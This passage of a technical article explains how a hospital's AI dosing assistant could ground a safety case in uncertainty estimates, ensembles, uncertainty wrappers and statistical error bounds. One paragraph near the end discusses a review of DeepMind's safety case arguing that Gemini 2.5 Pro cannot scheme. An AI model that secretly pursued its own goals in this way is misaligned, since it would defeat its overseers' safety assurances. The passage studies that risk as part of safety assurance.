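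In the dosing example, $E$ is zero because exactly one dose is correct. When the members give that dose probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their losses are 0.15 and 3.32 bits, or 1.74 on average. The pooled prediction of 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit, so 0.74 bits are visible and 1 bit is invisible. When both members give the correct dose a probability of 0.01, each member and the pooled prediction have a loss of 6.64 bits, so all of the error is invisible.

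For their main results, the researchers compared 72 sets of public models on web text from August 2026. The Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi families had been trained with several seeds. In a fourth group, the researchers paired Qwen2.5 models with Qwen3 models of similar size, although the two generations differ in much more than their seeds. The spread fell roughly as a power law, $N^{-\gamma}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $\gamma$ was between 0.118 and 0.200. The invisible part also followed a power law but fell faster.

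| Models | Fall in spread when size grows tenfold | Fall in invisible loss | Projected visible share at a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 37% | 48% | 19% (12% to 23%) |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 31% | 43% | 17% (10% to 20%) |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 30% | 45% | 19% (11% to 23%) |
| Qwen pairs | 24% | 47% | 33% (17% to 42%) |
| Delphi | 37% | 53% | 20% (11% to 25%) |

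According to these fits, only about 10% to 14% of the reducible loss is visible as disagreement between models at a billion parameters. Disagreement and shared error both shrink as models get larger, but shared error shrinks faster, so the visible share grows. Most of the loss would still be invisible at a trillion parameters, though that projection goes far beyond the largest models in the fits, which had about 14 billion.

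The visible share depends on $E$, which nobody can measure directly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate it at 0.317 nats per byte (a nat is 1.44 bits), with a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.334. The upper end is the lowest loss that any model they tested had achieved. The ranges in the table come from varying $E$ within these limits and leave out other sources of error, such as the choice of seeds and text. The visible share would fall with size instead of rising if $E$ were below a threshold, which is between 0.144 and 0.204 depending on the family. Those thresholds are below the plausible range, but that range depends on the assumed shape of the loss curves.

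The researchers also tried a method that doesn't need $E$, measuring how far the smaller models were from a stronger model used as a substitute for the truth. The visible share again rose overall with size in every family, although this method would miss any error that the stronger model shares. The power laws can't be extended forever. If total reducible loss follows one, which is also consistent with the data, the visible share would eventually exceed 100%.

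These measurements show that ordinary language models can have low disagreement and still share a large error. They come from pretrained models predicting web text, so they don't show what share of the dosing assistant's wrong answers an ensemble would reveal.

### Models that share their training

A hospital would probably build its ensemble from one supplier's base model, so the members would share nearly all of their training. To study the effect of sharing, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small character-level models, with up to 170 million parameters, and split each training run into branches that saw the remaining data in different orders. If the branches share the first $b$ units of a training run of length $T$, the fraction of an independent ensemble's spread that they lose is about

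$$0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}.$$

Branching halfway through training loses about 63% of the spread. For branching with a tenth of training left, the formula gives a loss of 82%, but this is an extrapolation, since the latest branch tested was at 62.5% of training. The formula also can't hold when the members share all of their training, because they would then be identical and the loss would be 100%.

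LoRA reduced the spread further. From that latest branch point, fully trained branches kept 25% to 38% of the independent spread in all but the smallest models, while pairs of LoRA adapters kept only 9% to 18%. Raising the adapters' rank didn't consistently help. The experiment had only one pair of adapters for each model size and rank, and the researchers tuned the learning rate only on the smallest of these models, so the percentages may not carry over to a hospital's assistant. But the result agrees with the study of 150 models, in which copies of one pretraining run had almost the same weak points after safety training. The researchers argue that methods based on the neighbourhood of a single trained solution have a similar limit. These would include the Laplace approximation, which they did not test.

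Training models to disagree improved their pooled predictions little or not at all. Rewarding a branch for differing from its parent raised the spread by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7, but it also raised the members' average loss by 93% to 106% of the added spread. Most of the extra disagreement therefore came from worse predictions.

Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, tested whether disagreement among the adapters in a LoRA ensemble predicts wrong answers. For each of two models, they trained five adapters with different seeds, took one answer from each, and computed the semantic entropy of the five answers. They treated high entropy as a sign of a gap in the model's knowledge.

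On trivia questions, the ensemble's AUROC for predicting errors was 0.499 for Llama 3 8B and 0.498 for Gemma 3 27B, no better than chance. Rewording the question five times worked much better, with AUROCs of 0.705 and 0.761. On school mathematics, the LoRA ensemble scored 0.598 and 0.500, and the other signals were also weak. The grading was rough: an answer counted as correct if its wording overlapped enough with the reference answer. Still, this test gives a developer little support for using low LoRA disagreement as evidence that the assistant knows its doses.

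### What more data would resolve

The standard account of the entropy decomposition treats disagreement as the uncertainty that more data would remove. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* objects that disagreement is only an estimate of this quantity, and can be a poor one. The true long-run reduction is

$$H[p_n(z)] - H[p_\infty(z)],$$

where $p_n$ is the prediction for an unknown $z$ after $n$ observations and $p_\infty$ is the prediction after unlimited data. Nobody has $p_\infty$, so the decomposition uses the members' mean entropy in place of its entropy. In effect, the current model has to guess what the future data will look like, and with few observations it may guess badly.

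Suppose a model predicts whether a patient will react to a new drug, and its prior gives equal weight to every reaction rate from 0% to 100%. Before any data, the averaged prediction is 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit. The mean entropy over all the possible rates is 0.72 bits. The difference, 0.28 bits, is the disagreement, and it estimates how much unlimited data would reduce the entropy. The actual reduction would be 0.92 bits if the true rate is 1% and zero if it is 50%. The estimate is right on average over the prior, but far off in both of these cases.

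The paper demonstrates the problem with models that are simple enough for exact Bayesian calculation and would find the true process given unlimited data. Their estimates were inaccurate with few observations and improved with more. A neural network adds two sources of error, because its architecture may be unable to represent the true process and its posterior is only approximate. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which assuming that data would remove all the uncertainty would have been more accurate than using the disagreement to estimate how much it would remove.

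This objection differs from the one about shared error because it applies even when the architecture is right and the calculation is exact. Shared error can persist however much data the members train on if their architecture can't represent the truth.

Disagreement has nevertheless been useful in active learning, where a developer uses a model to choose which examples to label next. In experiments that the paper reviews, selecting examples by disagreement worked better than selecting them by the model's total entropy, even though total entropy was the better estimate of the long-run reduction. The paper's explanation is that disagreement tracks how much the next observation is likely to reveal about the weights. In its simple test models, disagreement estimated this short-run gain more accurately than the long-run one, though the paper doesn't claim this always holds. The dosing assistant's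 developer could reasonably use disagreement to decide which new questions to add to the training data.

### The case for ensembles

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, give a justification for ensembles that doesn't require a prior. They first show what the Bayesian disagreement comes to with a large amount of data. For a question with two possible answers, it is approximately

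$$J \approx \frac{\text{variance of the predicted probability}}{2p(1-p)},$$

where $p$ is the true probability of one answer. The variance shrinks in proportion to the number of training examples. The denominator makes the same variance count about 13 times as much when $p$ is 0.98 as when it is 0.5, so disagreement is most pronounced where the models vary but the outcome is nearly certain.

The bootstrap can also estimate the variance. Jain and Bates give every training example a random weight, train a model on the weighted data, repeat this many times and compute the disagreement among the resulting models. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the ratio of this estimate to the Bayesian disagreement approaches 1 as the amount of data grows.

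They then split the bootstrap estimate into a part due to the data weights and a part due to the seeds, and measured both on three image classification tasks and one news classification task. The part due to the data was 0.21 to 0.55 times as large as the part due to the seeds. Disagreement in an ordinary deep ensemble, which varies only the seeds, was 83% to 94% as large as the seed part and ranked inputs in nearly the same order. These figures suggest that a deep ensemble captures between half and four fifths of the full bootstrap estimate.

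This is good evidence that deep ensembles measure something systematic, but the proof assumes that the invisible error is absent. It requires some setting of the weights to give exactly the true probabilities, which Jain and Bates acknowledge is doubtful for deep networks. It also assumes that training always finds the single best fit to the data. If it did, the seed would make no difference, so only the experiments support the link between the theory and seed ensembles. The largest language model in those experiments had 14.5 million parameters.

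Ravanbakhsh and colleagues provide more direct support. They tested whether spread predicts how far a model is from a stronger one on particular pieces of text. For the largest models tested in each public family, spread explained 27% to 54% of the variation in this distance, while a single model's entropy explained 10% to 27%. Spread was also generally higher on specialised material, such as chess games and chemical formulas, than on ordinary web text, in some cases several times higher. For the small character-level models, however, entropy predicted this distance better at every size.

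How well an uncertainty method appears to perform depends on the test. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 methods, including deep ensembles and a last-layer Laplace approximation, on images that several people had labelled. The labels gave a reference distribution for each image, so the researchers could compute a model's regret, which is how much its expected loss exceeds the best achievable. They then ranked the methods by how well their epistemic scores identified high-regret images, and by how well they did on three tests that are used more often.

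On one set of 10,000 images with about 50 labels each, the ranking of methods by regret had a correlation of 0.18 with the ranking by active learning. Its correlation with the rankings by how well methods detected unfamiliar images was 0.18 when those images resembled the training data and 0.04 when they were very different. Repeating the regret test with another seed gave nearly the same ranking (a correlation of 0.93), so the low correlations weren't just noise. Eight smaller datasets gave similar results, though the rankings were unstable on three of them. A developer who chooses a method because it detects unfamiliar questions therefore has little evidence that the method will also find the questions where the assistant does worse than it could.

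The regret ranking agreed much better with a ranking by selective prediction, in which a model withholds its least certain answers. Their correlation on the large set was 0.96. Paplhám and colleagues attribute this mostly to the data, since images with high regret usually also had high total error. They prove that the two tasks call for different scores. To minimise errors among released answers, a developer should rank answers by their total expected loss, whether or not more data could reduce it. The hospital needs this kind of ranking, because a wrong dose does the same harm whatever caused the uncertainty. Even a perfectly accurate epistemic score leaves out part of what the hospital needs to know. All these tests used images, and the reference labels could contain mistakes that the labellers shared.

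### What a developer can take from a posterior

With a good approximation to the posterior, the developer could claim in the safety case that, given the architecture, prior and training data, the plausible settings of the weights give nearly the same answers to a particular set of questions. This claim covers only outputs within one family of models. It can help show that an answer doesn't depend on an accident of training. A disagreement score could also help decide which doses a pharmacist checks first, if the developer has tested it on answers marked right or wrong.

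A claim based on an ensemble or weight posterior doesn't cover doubt about the model family itself. Like the posterior over theories in Bengio and colleagues' harm predictor, neither can show that the right model is missing. With explicit theories, the developer can at least ask pharmacologists what has been left out, but few people could identify what is missing from a collection of settings for a billion weights.

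The prior also affects how much the models' predictions differ, and developers often choose it for convenience. In the single-weight example, suppose the data contribute 20 to the $\Lambda$ of 25 and the prior contributes 5. If the developer switches to a narrower prior that has the same peak but contributes 80, $\Lambda$ rises to 100 and the standard deviation halves from 0.2 to 0.1. The models' predictions then differ less, even though the developer has no new evidence about the drug.

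The posterior reflects facts about the test, the deployment or the definition of harm only if they are part of the prior or the training data. An outdated answer key, a new ward or a newly defined harm would give the developer good reason to doubt the 1.6% bound but would not change the posterior.

If the hospital deploys the averaged ensemble instead of one checkpoint, it is using a new system with its own failure rate. Averaging may well reduce errors that the members don't all make, but the developer would have to grade the ensemble's own answers before claiming that fewer than 2% of them are wrong.

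## Building a claim the developer can defend

The developer can use the assistant's confidence in a safety case as it would use an expert's report. A radiologist's opinion that a shadow is harmless is useful to someone who knows how often she has said this about harmless shadows and how often about dangerous ones. The assistant's 2,000 marked answers give the developer a similar record.

### Confidence as an expert's report

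Bayes' rule shows how much a report should change the odds that an answer is right:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{report})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{report})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which for the dosing assistant depends on whether it reports a confidence of at least 0.95. The test had 1,700 right answers and 300 wrong ones, so the odds of a right answer are 5.7 to 1 before taking the confidence into account. The assistant reported high confidence for 1,188 of the right answers (70%) and 12 of the wrong ones (4%), which gives a likelihood ratio of about 17.5. Multiplying the initial odds by this ratio gives odds of 99 to 1, or a 1% chance that the answer is wrong. A confidence below 0.95 has a likelihood ratio of 0.31 and lowers the odds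 to 1.8 to 1.

Every number in this calculation comes from the developer's test, not from the assistant. Dividing 1,188 by 12 also gives 99, but keeping the two factors separate shows what happens if one of them changes. Suppose harder questions reduce the assistant's overall accuracy from 85% to 60% while the likelihood ratio stays the same. The odds that a confident answer is correct fall to 26 to 1, so 3.7% of confident answers are wrong. With this ratio, the assistant has to answer about 74% of all questions correctly to keep errors below 2% of its confident answers. The ratio might change as well, and even for the test questions it could plausibly be from 10 to 34, because the estimate rests on only 12 confident errors.

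Some researchers train a second model to learn this kind of record. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes a small model that reads a question, a response and the name of the model that wrote it, and estimates the probability that the response is correct. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, point out that developers already have to evaluate any confidence score on their own data before deployment. They use the same data to train a simple classifier, which combines existing scores with whether the model answered similar questions correctly. The classifier consistently did better than the original scores.

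Combining signals by hand is riskier. Suppose the assistant's ten sampled answers all agree on 90% of the questions it gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong, a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying 99 by 3 would give odds of 297 to 1, but this is valid only if agreement and confidence are independent among the right answers and among the wrong ones. The assistant may well repeat the errors it makes with high confidence. If it repeated all 12, agreement would provide no reassurance about a confident answer. The developer can avoid assuming independence by counting the errors among answers that pass both checks.

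### Uncertainty wrappers

A single likelihood ratio treats all confident answers alike, although some kinds of question may be much riskier than others. An uncertainty wrapper is software that runs alongside a model and estimates the chance of error from the conditions in which the model is working. Kläs and Sembach introduced the method in 2019. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, describe how it works:

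1. The developer lists measurable conditions that might affect the error rate. For a car's camera, these might include rain, darkness and dirt on the lens.
2. Using marked examples, a program builds a decision tree that sorts inputs by these conditions into groups with similar error rates.
3. The developer counts the errors in each group on fresh examples that represent the intended use, and computes an upper bound, $u$, at a chosen confidence level.
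4. A separate check estimates the chance, $s$, that the current input is outside the intended use. A system built for German roads could check the car's GPS position.
5. The wrapper combines the two estimates.

A cautious way to combine them is to count every out-of-scope answer as wrong. The chance of error is then at most

$$(1 - s)\,u + s,$$

which is never more than $u + s$. If $u$ is 1.5% and $s$ is 0.3%, the total is just under 1.8%.

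Domain experts can read the tree and object to a group that makes no sense. However, a small change in conditions can move an input into another group. In Gerber and colleagues' example, the estimate for a pedestrian might jump when the distance from the camera changes from 14.9 to 15.1 metres. The five smoother alternatives they tried were all harder to interpret.

In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a network that recognises traffic signs. They used 1,307 series of photographs taken as a car approached a sign, and added simulated rain, haze, motion blur and other defects. In the test, the network misclassified 7.9% of single images. Taking a majority vote over the images seen so far reduced this to 5.6%. The wrapper then picked out 65.9% of the cases as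 a group with an error rate of no more than 0.72%, with 99.9% confidence.

Each group needed at least 200 calibration examples. At that confidence level, 200 examples without an error give a bound of 3.4%, so a bound of 0.72% requires a much larger group. Groß and colleagues left out the scope check because all their images were within the intended use, so the 0.72% bound doesn't apply to a car that has left Germany.

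They also tested multiplying the error probabilities of successive images, as if the errors were independent. The resulting estimates were far too confident, because the same rain or dirty lens can cause one mistake after another.

Dependence between measurements is also a problem in medicine. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, built wrappers for networks that identify types of blood cell. They calibrated the wrappers at a confidence level of 99% on about 2.3 million measurements, but from only 33 donors. They used the individual uncertainties to compute a range for each cell type's share of a blood sample. Wide ranges helped identify suspicious results. In one sample, the network was right and the manual labels were wrong. In another, the cell types overlapped so much that a laboratory would need a new sample or different markers.

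In a third sample, the network was wrong and the range was too narrow. Jöckel and colleagues suggest this may be because measurements from the same donor are not independent. The hospital's developer would have the same problem with thousands of questions about a few dozen patients.

A clinical study shows why the scope check matters. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models that predict chronic kidney disease. A conformal method gave each patient a set of possible diagnoses meant to include the correct one 90% of the time. Four of the models met this target on patients from the original dataset. On a second group of patients, used as a stress test, the sets included the correct diagnosis only 21% to 25% of the time. The guarantee depends on both groups coming from the same distribution.

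For the dosing assistant, even a tree with a single split, between adults and children, would be useful. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1.7% for confident answers about adults (12 errors in 1,170) and 9.5% for confident answers about children (no errors in 30). The hospital can get a patient's age from the medical record, so the split doesn't depend on the assistant's judgement.

### Confidence in the whole case

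The 1.7% covers only the statistical step of the argument. The safety case also relies on correct marks, representative questions and the other items that no model signal can reveal. Some safety engineers try to express their confidence in all the steps as one number.

Barrett and colleagues did this for part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The argument was that a company would detect a new kind of attack and take its AI system offline within seven days. It depended on three claims: the company would detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within another five and shut the system down within one more. These claims and the four assumptions linking them to the evidence and the conclusion made seven components.

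The developer can combine the components by multiplying their probabilities, which assumes they are independent, or by adding up the doubt about each one and subtracting the total from 1. By either method, 95% confidence overall requires about 99.3% confidence in each component. Barrett and colleagues tried illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% for the three main claims, along with values for the assumptions, and got an overall confidence of 20% by the first method and zero by the second.

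Barrett and colleagues warn against taking such figures at face value. The same team and budget might support all three claims, so the claims may not be independent. They say both methods assume independence, but the second gives a valid lower limit without it. Adding any uncertain claim lowers the total confidence, so a more thorough case can look weaker. Even 95% might be too low when the possible harm is severe.

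The same arithmetic would be demanding for the hospital. If the assistant's true error rate for adults were 2%, it would make 12 or fewer errors in 1,170 answers in only 0.7% of tests. The test therefore supports the 2% limit at a confidence level of 99.3%. A confidence level describes how often a method errs, not the probability that a claim is true. Even if the developer treats the two as equivalent, the test is barely strong enough to be one of seven components. The developer would need equal confidence in the other six, such as the claim that next year's questions will resemble the test's, and for most of those it has no counts from which to calculate a confidence level.

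Barrett and colleagues took both methods from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, the designers of Assurance 2.0. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either method for general use, because the results are always very low and hardly depend on how the argument works. Suppose two inspections each have a 10% chance of missing a fault. Multiplying their reliabilities gives 81%, but if they fail independently, there is a 99% chance that at least one finds the fault. Bloomfield and Rushby's new method uses different formulas depending on why an argument has several parts. They apply it only after reviewers have found the argument logically sound and dealt with possible objections.

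There are reasons both to use numbers and to distrust them. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Bay of Pigs invasion, before which officials interpreted "fair chance" differently. They also mention the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty, while engineers had serious concerns about how the shuttle's seals would perform in the cold.

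NASA's *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any proposed method would give trustworthy results in practice. Supporters usually presented an example with a plausible result rather than a controlled experiment or a historical study. The work of applying these methods is probably a smaller obstacle. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) estimates that applying one of three methods to a case with about 350 elements would take 13 to 26 hours, based on assumed rather than measured times for each decision.

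A qualitative review can find faults in an argument that assigning probabilities to its premises would miss. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model can't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. One premise was that a model would need the stealth of a top human expert to do so. The reviewers found cases in which people had caused severe harm without stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million computers, and in 2012, a software error at Knight Capital led to losses of more than $460 million.

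The reviewers also asked how much more likely DeepMind's evidence would be if its claims were true than if they were false. This is a likelihood ratio, as in the dosing calculation. They found that the exercise made them examine the evidence more carefully, but that its outputs were not directly useful. The hospital's developer is in a better position because it can count how often high confidence accompanies right and wrong answers, whereas nobody has a comparable record of models that could and couldn't scheme.

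*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* concludes that a safety case needs both qualitative arguments and quantitative evidence. It also describes an approach by Hawkins and colleagues that pairs the safety argument with a separate confidence argument, which gives reasons for trusting the stated context, the evidence and each inference. The approach doesn't produce a single confidence score for the whole case. For the hospital, the context is the adult wards, the evidence is the marked test, and the main inference is from the test questions to next year's questions. The developer can report a statistical bound for the test and defend the rest with reasons that a reviewer can challenge.

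### The finished dosing claim

The developer can now make this claim:

> On the adult wards, fewer than 2% of the answers that this checkpoint releases without a pharmacist's check are wrong.

The evidence is 12 errors in 1,170 confident answers about adults, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 1.7%.

The developer is restricting the claim to adults because it has too little evidence about children. Excluding children slightly worsens the result, because all 30 answers about them were correct. This matters because restricting a claim after seeing the results can look like selecting favourable data.

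The safety case also has to state the conditions under which the claim holds:

- The pharmacists marked the test answers correctly, and a second group has checked a sample of their marks.
- The test questions were independent and resemble those that the adult wards will send.
- The weights, prompt, decoder settings and 0.95 threshold are the same as in the test, and the developer chose the threshold in advance.
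- The software reads each patient's age from the medical record and holds back every answer about a child.

The last condition leaves little room for error. If every answer mistakenly released about a child were wrong, the total would exceed 2% once these made up more than about 0.35% of released answers. The software can check every released answer against the patient's date of birth, so the hospital doesn't have to estimate this share from a sample.

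For now, all questions about children go to a pharmacist. The pharmacist's checks can also supply the missing evidence, ideally if the pharmacist works out each dose before seeing the assistant's answer. To bring the 95% upper bound on the error rate for children just below 2%, the developer needs at least 149 marked answers about children with a confidence of 0.95 or more and no errors. An assistant with a true error rate of 1% would have only a 22% chance of getting all 149 right, so the developer should probably plan a larger test. With 1,000 answers and up to 12 errors allowed, the same assistant would pass about 79% of the time.

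The developer has to choose the size of this test in advance. Suppose it planned for 149 answers, found one error and extended the test to 236, the number at which one error would normally be acceptable. With two chances to pass, an assistant with a true error rate of 2% would pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Once both groups have passed, the overall error rate is below 2% whatever the mix of adults and children. To have 95% confidence in both results together, the developer needs a 97.5% bound for each group, which takes 183 children's answers without an error instead of 149.

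The claim expires whenever the developer changes the weights, the prompt or the tools. The new version needs its own test, in which it may make at most 15 errors in 1,170 confident answers about adults. Until it passes, the hospital can keep using the old version or have a pharmacist check every answer.

Other changes can invalidate the claim. The review of DeepMind's case recommends that a developer justify how long its safety case remains valid and say what observed behaviour would end it. The hospital could suspend releases when official dosing guidance changes, until the developer has retested the affected drugs. It could also grade 200 randomly chosen released answers each month and suspend releases if seven or more are wrong. With a true error rate of 1%, this would cause a false alarm in about 0.4% of months. If the rate rose to 5%, the check would have an 88% chance of detecting the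 problem in a given month. It would often miss a rise to 3%, so it can't replace the retests.

### What each signal and method supports

Surveys usually classify uncertainty methods by where the signal comes from. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) lists five classes, including methods based on token probabilities, internal states and agreement between samples. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) also classifies estimates by what they are meant to predict, such as whether an answer is correct or whether the question was too vague. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) covers ways to use the estimates, including recalibration, abstention and statistical bounds on risk. A safety case also has to specify whether each number describes the model's confidence or the developer's uncertainty.

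| Signal or method | What it measures | Whose uncertainty | What it supports | What the developer must assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | How likely a checkpoint is to write a given text | The model's | Rates of exact outputs for given prompts | The decoder is the deployed one and the mix of prompts is known |
| Semantic entropy | How much sampled answers differ in meaning | The model's | Choosing which answers to check first | Errors vary between samples and the judge groups meanings correctly |
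| Stated confidence | The confidence a model writes when asked | The model's | Ranking answers and triggering checks | Marked answers from the same setup show that it tracks errors |
| Likelihood ratio for high confidence | How much more often right answers get high confidence than wrong ones | The developer's, about one answer | The chance that a confident answer is right | Accuracy and the ratio are the same in deployment |
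| Expected calibration error | The average gap between confidence and accuracy | The model's, compared with marked answers | Comparing and correcting confidence scores | Each bin has enough answers and errors don't cancel within it |
| Upper confidence bound | The highest failure rate reasonably consistent with a test | The developer's | A limit on one checkpoint's failure rate | Questions are independent and representative, and marks are correct |
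| Learn then Test | Which thresholds keep errors below a limit | The developer's | Choosing a threshold and making a claim from the same data | The candidate thresholds are fixed in advance and deployment resembles the test |
| Reweighted test results | The error rate for a new mix of questions | The developer's | An estimate under covariate shift | Correct answers stay the same and the test includes every kind of question |
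| Average Thresholded Confidence | Accuracy estimated from unmarked answers | The developer's | An early warning that accuracy has fallen | The threshold still balances right and wrong answers |
| Uncertainty wrapper | A limit on errors under given conditions, plus the chance of being out of scope | The developer's | Different limits for different kinds of input | Calibration data are representative and the scope check works |
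| Retraining with several seeds | How much checkpoints from one recipe differ | The developer's, about the next version | Planning tests for future versions | The recipe stays the same and the runs reveal the full variation |
| Deep ensemble | Disagreement between models from one recipe | The models' | Choosing questions to label or check | Disagreement tracks errors, which the models don't all share |
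| Weight posterior | Which weights are plausible given the training data and a prior | The model family's | Showing that an answer doesn't depend on one setting of the weights | The model family, prior and approximation are adequate |
| Cautious harm predictor | The highest probability of harm under any plausible theory | The predictor's | Blocking actions that might be too dangerous | The true theory is on the list and the records of harm are accurate |
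| Confidence in a whole safety case | How strongly people believe that the argument holds | The developer's or reviewer's | Finding the weakest steps and comparing arguments | The judgements are sound and the method fits the argument's structure |
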